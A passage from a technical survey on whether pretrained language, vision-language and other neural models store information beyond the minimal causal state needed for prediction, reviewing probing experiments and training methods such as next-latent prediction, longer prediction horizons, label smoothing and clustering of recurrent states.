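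But some activation that the model can still read must depend on the route, because the forecasts differ even though the weights and the continuation are the same. Beckmann and colleagues found one such dependence. The model computes its current position partly from its stored record of recent positions. When they deleted that record, the share of current intersections they could identify fell from almost 100% to 15%. Deleting the same number of random directions changed that share by at most 0.4 percentage points.

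A minimal predictor that knew the current intersection and the destination would not need most of this record. This model needs it because it uses the old positions to compute the new one. The network could lose the obsolete coin without harm, but here it depends on information that a better-organised predictor could discard. An ablation that raises the loss therefore doesn't prove that the deleted information belongs to the causal state. It may only show how this particular network arrives at its predictions.

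## Evidence from probing pretrained language and vision-language models

Experimenters know which pasts are equivalent for prediction in the coin and taxi-route examples, but nobody knows this for the text and pictures that pretrained models process. Researchers can still ask such a model a narrow question and check whether its activations hold details that the answer doesn't require.

### What remains of a picture behind a one-word answer

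Fedzechkina and colleagues ran this test on three vision-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They asked the models questions with one-word answers about whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. Some pictures were computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, and others were ordinary photographs.

They fitted linear probes to the hidden states that produce the reply and to the *logits*, the scores a model gives the tokens in its vocabulary before converting the scores to probabilities. They also used the *tuned lens*, which translates each layer's vector into the logits the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer form a trajectory.

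The question always gives the object's shape and sometimes its colour, material or size, but never its position or the number of other objects. For the photographs, the question was about something other than a person, and the probe had to detect whether a person was present. The table below shows the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, except in the column for other objects, which shows the average error in their predicted number.

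| What the probe reads | Shape | Colour | Size | Position | Other objects (error) | Person in photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Yes/no trajectory | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| About 500 logits | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| About 70 logits | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Two logits | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
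| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The network discards little of this information. Probes did about as well on the last layer as on the best one, and nearly as well on some 500 logits as on the hidden states. The details disappear only when the observer keeps just the scores for "yes" and "no". The other two models showed the same pattern.

Fedzechkina and colleagues also compared how well probes predicted object attributes that the question mentioned and those it didn't. The probes were more accurate for the mentioned attributes, but they also predicted the others well from about the top 20 logits. These other attributes had almost no effect on the probability of answering "yes" or "no".

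Prompt recovery from hidden states had already suggested that such details would be present. The probes show that many of them are also easy to read out. But some of the scores may come from the question instead of the picture. The researchers described each object in the fewest words that would single it out, so a question about "a cylinder" implies that the scene has no other cylinder, and a longer description suggests a more crowded scene. In the photographs, a question about a tennis racket makes it more likely that the picture includes a person. A probe given only the question would show how much of the scores comes from this. The wording of the questions probably can't explain the accurate counts of other objects, since the descriptions come in only four lengths.

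### Why an unasked detail may not be surplus

If a question about a picture doesn't mention a cube in it, the cube's colour is irrelevant to the one-word reply, but the user may ask about the cube next. Two pictures that differ only in that colour therefore lead to the same reply but have different futures, so they belong to different causal states, which is an example of next-token degeneracy.

Suppose the cube is equally likely to be any of eight colours, and someone later asks for its colour in one conversation in 1,000. A model that had lost the colour would have 3 bits of extra prediction loss in that conversation, or 0.003 bits per conversation on average. An optimal predictor of the entire conversation must store all 3 bits to avoid that small average loss.

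Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that the information bottleneck defines an optimal representation relative to a chosen target, while a general-purpose model has to support follow-up questions, captions and other uses that nobody can list in advance. They leave open what the target is for such a model. One could choose the distribution of conversations in the training data, but nobody knows its probabilities, and users may continue their conversations differently from those in the training data.

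The answer also depends on which activations count as the representation. The model as a whole must hold the cube's colour, but the vector that produces the one-word reply need not, because the picture stays in the context. If that vector also holds the colour, the copy is redundant but not surplus. The causal state already determines the colour, so the copy adds nothing to $H[R\mid S]$.

Experiments with follow-up questions suggest that models rely on the original picture. To avoid recomputing earlier positions, a transformer stores their attention keys and values in a *KV cache*. *Keep the Reasoning, Read the Image* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that saves memory by deleting cache entries that seem unimportant. When a simple question about a chart came first, the deletions lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. When the same question came after a round of reasoning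 about another question, accuracy fell by 24.3 points, because the method had by then removed 97.9% of the chart's entries. Protecting a small set of those entries from deletion recovered 17.7 points.

The information a model needs for the current question is also a poor guide to what it will need for later ones. In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention a model paid to each region of a picture during the first question, then removed regions and measured the loss on later answers. Across 200 dialogues, attention and later usefulness had a slightly negative correlation (−0.10). Removing the whole picture raised the loss on later answers by an average of 0.46 bits per token, but lowered it in a quarter of the dialogues. The model could often recover a fact from its earlier replies if it had stated the fact, but not reliably if it hadn't.

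Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked a model which quarter of a scene contained a certain object, and then how many objects of a given colour were in that quarter. They blocked attention to the picture during the second exchange but kept everything the model had computed in the first. This had almost no effect on accuracy if the first reply had listed the objects' colours, but accuracy fell if the reply had named only the quarter. In one test, the model could not attend to the picture while processing the second question. It was right 69% of the time if it could attend to the picture throughout its answer, and 33% if it lost access after 64 tokens. When access was blocked from the start of the answer, the model mostly stated that the object from the first question was the only one there.

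In the first exchange, every text position had full access to the picture. If those positions held the colours as readably as the hidden states that Fedzechkina and colleagues probed, Osaka's model made little use of that information. This comparison is only suggestive because the models were different. Text positions can also carry image information that a model does use. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model still described pictures with an F1 score of 0.4, where 1 is perfect, when image information could reach its answer only through the positions of the question.

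Much of what a model stores is redundant. *KVzip* (2025) describes a method that shrinks the key-value cache by up to 70% with negligible loss of accuracy, even on questions that arrive after compression. Such compression removes duplicates and entries that the model barely uses, so it doesn't measure how much the model stores about the past beyond the causal state.

### A conversation that allows no further questions

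To ensure that a colour the user hasn't asked about is surplus, an experimenter needs a context in which no further question can follow. She could train a model on two kinds of conversation, each opening with its own marker. After one marker, the user asks a single question about a picture and the conversation ends with the reply. After the other, the user may ask more questions. If she colours the objects at random, any colour the user doesn't ask about in a single-question conversation is useless for prediction once the question has arrived.

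She would then probe the reply position for the unasked colour under both markers. If the probe did equally well, the model would be storing surplus information after the single-question marker, and finding the colour in ordinary conversations would not show that the model was keeping it for later. If the probe did worse after the single-question marker, at least some of the information in ordinary conversations would depend on the prospect of further questions. Telling an existing model that this is the last question would be a weaker test, since its training may not have taught it to rely on such statements.

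Whether the cache must contain surplus information also depends on the order of the question and picture. If the picture comes first, its positions must hold every colour the user might ask about, and a transformer does not revise those vectors when it reads the question, so the complete cache will contain surplus information whatever the network has learned. If the question comes first, the network could leave out colours it doesn't ask about as it reads the picture.

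A model might encode details even where they don't help prediction. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies a reason. It divides the gradient that shapes a feature at one position into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token there, the *pre-cached* part from later positions that read the feature through attention, and the *shared* part from the rest of the computation, which uses the same weights. Because the weights are shared, a network that learns to encode colour where it matters may also encode it where it doesn't.

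In a transformer trained on Othello moves, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero for squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, but the parts due to pre-caching and shared weights were positive. Probes read these squares less accurately than the squares that did affect the next move, though still better than chance. Pre-cached features may belong to the minimal statistic for predicting the entire future. Shared weights can produce features that no later prediction needs, so they are a plausible source of information beyond that minimal statistic.

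Tracing gradients requires retraining the model, so Rofin and colleagues also propose a test for finished models. They remove a feature at position $i$ and compute

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

where $d_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for token $j$ with and without the feature. A large $Q$ means that the feature mainly affects later tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, features related to code and other formal text were especially common at both extremes. For an unasked colour, the experimenter would also need the size of each effect, because a ratio of two tiny numbers says little. And as with the taxi model's record of old positions, a large effect on later tokens would show that the model uses the colour, not that prediction requires it.

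### Searching for belief states in Gemma

A probe requires the researcher to choose a property in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) instead searches a pretrained model for activations that fill a simplex, the shape formed by all possible beliefs over a set of hidden states. This shape is a triangle for three states and a tetrahedron for four.

He began with a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. He grouped features whose directions lay close to a common low-dimensional subspace, once into 512 groups and once into 768. For each candidate group, he fitted a second network that expresses the group's contribution to the residual stream as a mixture of the corners of a simplex. Thirteen groups fitted a simplex with three or four corners well enough for further checks. A language model's descriptions of the corners suggested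 distinctions such as formal versus conversational style, or first, second and third person.

A set of features can fill a triangle without representing a belief if each feature covers its own region. Levinson therefore tested whether the mixture proportions predicted the model's next-token log-probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Of the 13 groups, three passed on activations near the corners and four passed on activations in the interior. Two passed both tests, so five passed at least one. He also made three comparison groups from randomly chosen features, and none passed.

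This contrast is weak because there were only three random groups. If five of the 16 groups passed and random groups were as likely to pass as the others, all three random groups would fail 29% of the time. The test is also fairly lenient, because a group of 26 features can beat its best member by pooling several unrelated signals. Levinson raises this possibility for the group with the strongest predictive result, in which the average $R^2$ near the corners was 0.61 for the mixture and 0.54 for the best feature.

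He then pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Eight groups had clear enough descriptions for this test. They scored 0.12 to 0.42, but the random groups scored 0.15 to 0.36. Only one group had the top steering score and also passed the prediction test. It seems to track grammatical person, but the judge could not reliably recognise one of its three corners, and its predictive advantage disappeared in the interior of the triangle.

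One of the 13 candidates has partial support from both kinds of check. Levinson had first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five known processes at once, and the method found all five, with $R^2$ between 0.31 and 0.89. In Gemma there is no true belief to compare with, and Levinson names the lack of verifiable labels as the main obstacle.

Confirming these candidates would not be enough to measure minimality. A confirmed triangle would show that the model represents a belief about one variable, such as grammatical person. It would not establish that two texts are equivalent pasts, so the thousands of features outside the triangle could be surplus or necessary for prediction.

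Planting a variable in the text, as Jerpelea did, supplies a known belief but doesn't fully solve this problem. If the experimenter stopped steering the text halfway through, the planted variable would have no further direct effect, but the words it had already influenced would still help predict later ones. A probe that recovered the variable might only be detecting those words. A cleaner design would plant something provably irrelevant to the rest of the text, like the obsolete coin.

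### What a probe's score can establish

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe on one of the networks distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on sentences in mixed tenses.

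Much of this information, which the task did not require, came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with rather than from training on the task. In the same kind of network trained on the ordinary task, starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4% (guessing gives 50%). Because tense never varied during training, the networks also had no reason to learn to ignore it. Ravichander and colleagues addressed this with synthetic tasks in which an irrelevant property varied at random, and probes still recovered that property well above chance.

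A probe can also score well by memorising, for example, which words are usually nouns. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random labels, which can expose this. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes *control tasks* in which each word type gets a random label. Even memorised word identities can matter for surplus, though, because if the probe can recover an old word that no longer affects the future, the representation holds surplus information.

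A probe can also fail to find information that the model has. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a model identified some visual concepts at least 93% of the time, while none of the tested probes exceeded 67% on them. The probes read an average over all the positions covering an object, which may have diluted the signal for several concepts that concerned a small part of a person, such as the hair. The choice of probe also mattered in the yes/no experiment, where a small convolutional network read the presence of a person from Qwen's trajectory with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the linear probe.

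The gap between readable and used information can appear early in training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined six Pythia language models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. In the earliest copies tested, from step 1,000 of 143,000, linear probes already separated the values of the target variable almost perfectly. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect on the models' answers in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made the answers worse in four and better in one.

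*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether directions that reveal a word's broader category also control the model's word predictions, and finds a similar gap. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often reasonably easy to decode, but changing it had little effect on the predictions.

Xun changed only one direction at one layer, so Jiang's objection that the model may read the same information along another direction applies. In the truth-probe experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6.1% of the answers. When they selected 16 features by both alignment and activity, removing them flipped 17.6%. Testing only the first set would have led them to underestimate how much the model relied on what the probe was reading.

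## Training methods that press for compact representations, and their costs

Extra pressure for compactness would change representations very little if ordinary training already made them minimal. Researchers have applied such pressure in several ways, and the representations do change. But a method can add information that a representation lacked as well as remove information it didn't need, so a change alone doesn't show that the original representation stored too much.

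*Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) uses one loss term to score predictions of the future and another to penalise $I(z_t;x_{1:t})$, the information that the state $z_t$ holds about the past, so that the state does not simply memorise its input. In *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, the four-state and eight-state representations predict equally well, but their mutual information with the past is 1.34 and 1.74 respectively. A moderate penalty therefore favours the four-state representation, while too strong a penalty removes information that prediction needs. *Rethinking Selectivity in State Space Models* (2025) sets a stricter goal, the minimal sufficient statistic itself, and allows no trade-off between prediction and compression.

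### Next-latent prediction

The method of Teoh and colleagues, next-latent prediction or NextLat, contains no such penalty. It trains a transformer together with a small auxiliary network:

1. The transformer reads the text and produces a final-layer vector $h_t$ at each position, from which it predicts the next token as usual.
2. The auxiliary network receives $h_t$ and the token that actually came next, and predicts the transformer's next vector as $\hat h_{t+1}=h_t+f(h_t,x_{t+1})$.
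3. One extra loss term measures the distance between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the real $h_{t+1}$. Another compares the token probabilities that the two vectors give.
4. After training, the developers discard the auxiliary network and run the transformer normally.

The auxiliary network has no access to the earlier text. Suppose a letter gives a name in its first line, and an ordinary transformer retrieves the name only at position $t+1$, where it is needed. The auxiliary network could not predict that part of $h_{t+1}$ unless $h_t$ already contained the name, so the extra loss trains the transformer to store the name in $h_t$.

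If both kinds of prediction are perfect, $h_t$ is a sufficient statistic. It gives the right probabilities for the next token. For any token that might follow, the auxiliary network then gives the next vector, which has the right probabilities for the token after that:

$$P(x_{t+1},x_{t+2}\mid x_{1:t})=P(x_{t+1}\mid h_t)\,P(x_{t+2}\mid h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=h_t+f(h_t,x_{t+1}).$$

Repeating the step covers the entire future, so the extra loss gives a transformer the kind of updatable state that a recurrent network has by design. Teoh and colleagues call this a belief state, but they use the term for any sufficient statistic, minimal or not.

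This argument does not show that the vector is minimal. A forecaster who remembers the last ten symbols can update her record by adding the new symbol and dropping the oldest, so her record meets both conditions exactly. A state that carries the obsolete coin forward unchanged also does, and the $h_t+\dots$ form of the auxiliary network makes this copying easy.

The distance term could even add surplus information to $h_t$. Teoh and colleagues treat the real $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target, so the term adjusts $h_t$ to match it and never adjusts $h_{t+1}$ to make it easier to predict. If attention brings useless old text into $h_{t+1}$, the term pushes $h_t$ to hold that text too. Any pressure towards minimality has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the auxiliary network's limited capacity. Teoh and colleagues suggest that this network's width acts as a bottleneck, but they did not test the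 effect of changing it.

### Measures of compactness on the taxi routes

The taxi experiment compared NextLat with an ordinary transformer and two methods that also predict later tokens. *Multi-token prediction* predicts each of several later tokens separately, while *joint multi-token prediction* predicts each one given the tokens in between. NextLat and these two methods all predicted eight steps beyond the next token or state.

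| Training method | Valid routes | Valid routes after forced detours | Compression score | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 87.0% | 0.32 | 215.8 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 52.7 |

The compression score is the state-merging test from Vafa and colleagues. The *effective rank* is roughly the number of directions over which the final vectors spread. It is computed from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a matrix of those vectors, divided by their sum to give shares $p_i$:

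$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

All four models always ranked a legal turn first, but their effective ranks differed by a factor of four. Ordinary training did not find the most compact solution with this accuracy, as one would expect if training has to target compactness specifically.

The two measures give different results for multi-token prediction, which reduced the rank almost as much as NextLat but merged equivalent routes no better than ordinary training. Neither measures surplus information directly. The compression score depends only on outputs, and the rank measures size, whereas *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) says that minimality concerns information content. A better test would be to probe each of the four models for the route taken, at the same intersection and with the same destination, and compare the results.

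### Evidence that NextLat adds missing information

The other experiments mostly show that NextLat makes the vectors closer to sufficient. Teoh and colleagues trained models on short children's stories, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead. Probes on NextLat's vectors predicted the next token as well as probes on the ordinary transformer's vectors, and predicted distant tokens better. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, a single step of latent prediction raised accuracy from 33.1% to 54.8%. Accuracy was 50.7% using only the distance term and 38.2% using only the term that compares token probabilities.

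A more direct test had the auxiliary network track the combined effect of a series of permutations of five objects. The transformers trained on 12-step sequences failed on sequences of 36. The auxiliary network, which took only its first state from the transformer and then updated that state by itself, was over 95% accurate at 36 steps, so its state must have held nearly everything the task required.

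The benefits were smaller in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was 58.8% with ordinary training and 58.8% or 59.2% with NextLat, depending on the horizon. The one-step version raised perplexity, a measure of next-token loss, from 10.52 to 10.83, an increase of about 0.04 bits per token. An ideal network could meet NextLat's conditions without any increase by storing the causal state, but a finite transformer apparently has to give up some accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. The auxiliary network can also draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once, which made text generation up to 3.3 times faster.

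*Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) adopts the method for the same reason: a model's final vector may not summarise all the relevant context.

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* combines NextLat with a form of attention in which some heads retrieve how two positions are related instead of copying content from one to the other. It trains models on 10 million words, for a competition in learning language from little data. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, models with NextLat scored 0.83 percentage points higher than a matched group without it. The change in attention added about 2.5 points. NextLat models also predicted human reading times better, which fits the idea that people have to compress what they hear before they forget it. But these tests measure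 only the models' behavior, so a gain could come from more complete vectors, more compact ones or simply a richer training signal.

### Longer prediction horizons

Predicting further ahead can also make a representation more compact in one sense. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, studied a corridor with $S$ positions, each labelled by an arbitrary code that doesn't indicate which positions are next to it. A network receives a position and a move of up to $A$ steps in either direction, and predicts the new position. They call $A$ the prediction horizon.

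The last hidden layer showed no clear order when moves were short, but with moves of up to half the corridor, the positions lay in order along a curve, even though the codes contained no information about which positions were adjacent. The horizon at which this order appeared grew in proportion to the length of the corridor.

Ratzon and Barak trace the effect to the best linear map from inputs to outputs. When the corridor's ends join to form a ring, one of their estimates for the number of directions that matter in this map is

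$$\frac{S^3}{(2A+1)(S^2+2AS+S-4A^2-4A-1)}.$$

For 100 positions, this gives about 32 directions when $A=1$, 4 when $A=10$ and 1.6 when $A=25$. A long horizon thus concentrates the task in a few directions, and gradient descent in deep networks tends to prefer such solutions. For a linear network with $L$ layers and combined weight matrix $W$, earlier work found that training in effect minimises

$$\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2},$$

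where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$. As $L$ grows, this penalises the number of directions in use more than their strength. The pressure comes from how the network is built and trained, since the prediction loss itself contains no such term.

However, the reduction is in dimensions rather than bits. Telling apart a hundred equally common positions along a curve takes 6.6 bits, the same as for a hundred scattered points. In general, a longer horizon can't reduce the information that prediction requires, because a statistic sufficient for predicting the next ten steps is also sufficient for predicting the next one. A longer horizon instead pushes the representation towards sufficiency. Conversely, *Latent Representation and Simulation of Markov Processes via Time-Lagged Information Bottleneck* (2023) describes how a representation compressed to hold only what one horizon needs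 can predict perfectly at that horizon but still produce errors when used to simulate longer periods.

Teoh and colleagues prove that joint multi-token prediction produces a sufficient state if it covers enough tokens for their probabilities to determine those of the entire future. The number of tokens required depends on the process. Two are enough for the Zero-One-Random process, but a long text may need thousands. NextLat needs only one step, because each vector must predict the next vector.

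### Label smoothing as an information bottleneck

Label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers, takes a small share $\alpha$ of the target probability from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels. With ten labels and $\alpha=0.1$, the target is 0.91 instead of 1 for the correct label, and 0.01 instead of 0 for each of the others.

Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, treats the network's answer as a label drawn at random from its output probabilities. If no input appears with two different labels and the network is flexible enough, the best network under label smoothing keeps as much information about the label as its level of compression allows. With ten equally common labels, the answer carries 3.32 bits of information about the input without smoothing and 2.60 bits with $\alpha=0.1$. All of this information is about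 the label, so the information lost to smoothing is useful, not surplus.

The guarantee doesn't cover the hidden layers, which Kudo notes could stay redundant while the output is compressed. He therefore tested the last hidden layer of a network trained to classify photographs, each partly covered by a random handwritten digit. The digit carries no information about the correct label, so any information the network keeps about it is surplus. Kudo trained a new classifier to read the digit from that layer. This classifier was much less accurate when the network had been trained with label smoothing, while the network's accuracy on the photographs did not change significantly.

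Of these interventions, this one comes closest to isolating surplus information. After ordinary training, the digit could still be read from the representation. Extra pressure for compactness made it harder to read without hurting performance on the task. It is unclear whether the pressure removed the information about the digit or only made it harder to extract, for the same reason as in the earlier probing experiments.

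The assumption that each input has one correct label does not hold for text. In the weather town, smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ would turn the correct forecast of 0.9 into 0.86 and increase the average prediction loss by about 0.01 bits a day. Kudo found a similar problem with images that people had labelled differently, where other solutions kept more information about the label at the same level of compression.

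### Clustering recurrent states into causal states

*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) describes an older method that handles sufficiency and minimality in separate stages. It was designed for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent sees only part of its surroundings, so it needs a summary of what it has seen and done.

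The method first trains a recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward from the history and the chosen action. If the network predicts perfectly, its state is sufficient for prediction and refines the causal states. The method then divides these continuous states into finitely many groups, for example by using $k$-means to group nearby vectors. A second network learns to reproduce the first network's predictions from the group alone. The smallest set of groups that still allows good predictions is the estimate of the causal states. In small grid worlds, the groups and the moves between them form a map that an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can use for planning.

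Searching for the smallest number of groups directly favors minimality, unlike NextLat and longer horizons. But $k$-means groups vectors by distance, which may not reflect what the vectors predict. Suppose a network trained on the Golden Mean process stores the last two symbols and encodes the older one more strongly. With two groups, $k$-means would put 11 with 10, although they require different forecasts. The search would then settle on three groups, one more than the number of causal states. Clustering can therefore preserve surplus information if the recurrent state encodes it strongly enough.

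### When compression hides an unfamiliar input

A network that discards everything irrelevant to its labels may fail to detect that an input is nothing like its training data. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studied this in classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Every training image is a slide, so features that distinguish slides from other images don't help identify the tissue type.

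Write $x_d$ for these domain features, $x_y$ for the features that determine the label $y$, and $z$ for the representation. If $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent, the representation that minimises

$$I(x_d,x_y;z)-\beta I(z;y)$$

while remaining sufficient for the label has $I(x_d;z)=0$. Any information about $x_d$ would increase the first term without improving the second. Yang, Kar and colleagues call this outcome inevitable for supervised learning, but the proof assumes full compression, and ordinary training doesn't minimise this formula.

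Their experiments still show a large effect. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset and used a detector that compared each image's vector with its nearest neighbours in the training set. They set its threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured how often it accepted unfamiliar ones. With vectors from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a broad range of images, the detector wrongly accepted 0.9% of images from other domains, averaged over ten datasets. After they trained the network further on the single-domain labels, it accepted 25.4%. For held-out classes from the same domain, however, wrong acceptances fell from 79.7% to 61.9%.

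Some of the information remained. A different detector that measures distance from the typical vectors of each class reduced the 25.4% to 18.5% on the same trained network, whereas one that uses only the network's confidence accepted 43.0%. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure $I(x_d;z)$ and that a detector can also perform poorly because it uses the available information badly.

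To fix this, they kept two representations. The original DINOv2 rejects images from other domains, and the trained classifier evaluates the rest. Together they accepted 3.2% of images from other domains and 65.2% of the held-out classes.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They compared the layers of an image classifier trained on 100 varied classes. Layers in which images of the same class clustered more tightly were better for detecting unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77).

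The two results are probably compatible. Tight clusters leave empty space between them, and an unfamiliar image stands out if its representation falls there. But if the image differs from the training data only in features the network ignores, its representation falls inside a cluster. A network that must separate 100 varied classes needs many features, so it ignores few differences. A network trained on tissue slides can ignore almost everything that distinguishes a slide from a street sign, so a street sign's representation may fall inside a cluster.

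### New tasks, leaks and spurious cues

Harun and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each layer to recognise classes that the network had never seen. Collapse hurt performance on these classes (the correlation between the two was −0.60). Differences within a class aren't needed to predict the original labels, but a new task may depend on them. Kudo cites earlier work which found that label smoothing also makes features less useful for other tasks. Harun and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the vectors in the main network spread out, and placed a separate, strongly collapsed layer on top for detection.

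In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot that washes dishes can ignore the kitchen wallpaper. But if its owner later asks which room has striped wallpaper, a robot that kept only a minimal representation can't answer. Discarded information can also become useful when the distribution changes. The forecaster doesn't need her thirty-year diary while each day repeats the last with probability 0.9, but if the climate shifts, she can estimate the new probability from recent entries but not from today's alone. This is less of a problem for a transformer than for a recurrent network, because a transformer can still access its earlier context.

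Information that a model keeps but doesn't need for prediction does harm when someone else can read it. Kudo's covered photographs are a small example of this risk, and the vision-language models whose logits revealed unmentioned objects are an example from systems that people use. Compression helps only if it actually removes the information.

Surplus information can also lead a network to rely on the wrong cue. Kudo describes a classifier from earlier work that learned to tell cows from camels partly by whether the background was green or brown. He tested a similar case by surrounding a handwritten digit with cropped fragments of itself, which add no information to the whole digit. Maps of the regions that influenced each network's answer showed that an ordinary network responded to the fragments, while one trained with label smoothing responded mainly to the whole digit. Their accuracy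 was almost the same, at 97.99% and 98.05% respectively.

Compression is only a partial defence, however. It favoured dropping the fragments because they were less informative than the whole digit. But if every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background predicts the label as well as the animal's shape does. A representation that keeps only the background is then as minimal as one that keeps only the shape, and it fails on a cow photographed on a beach. A network that kept both would at least still contain the shape.
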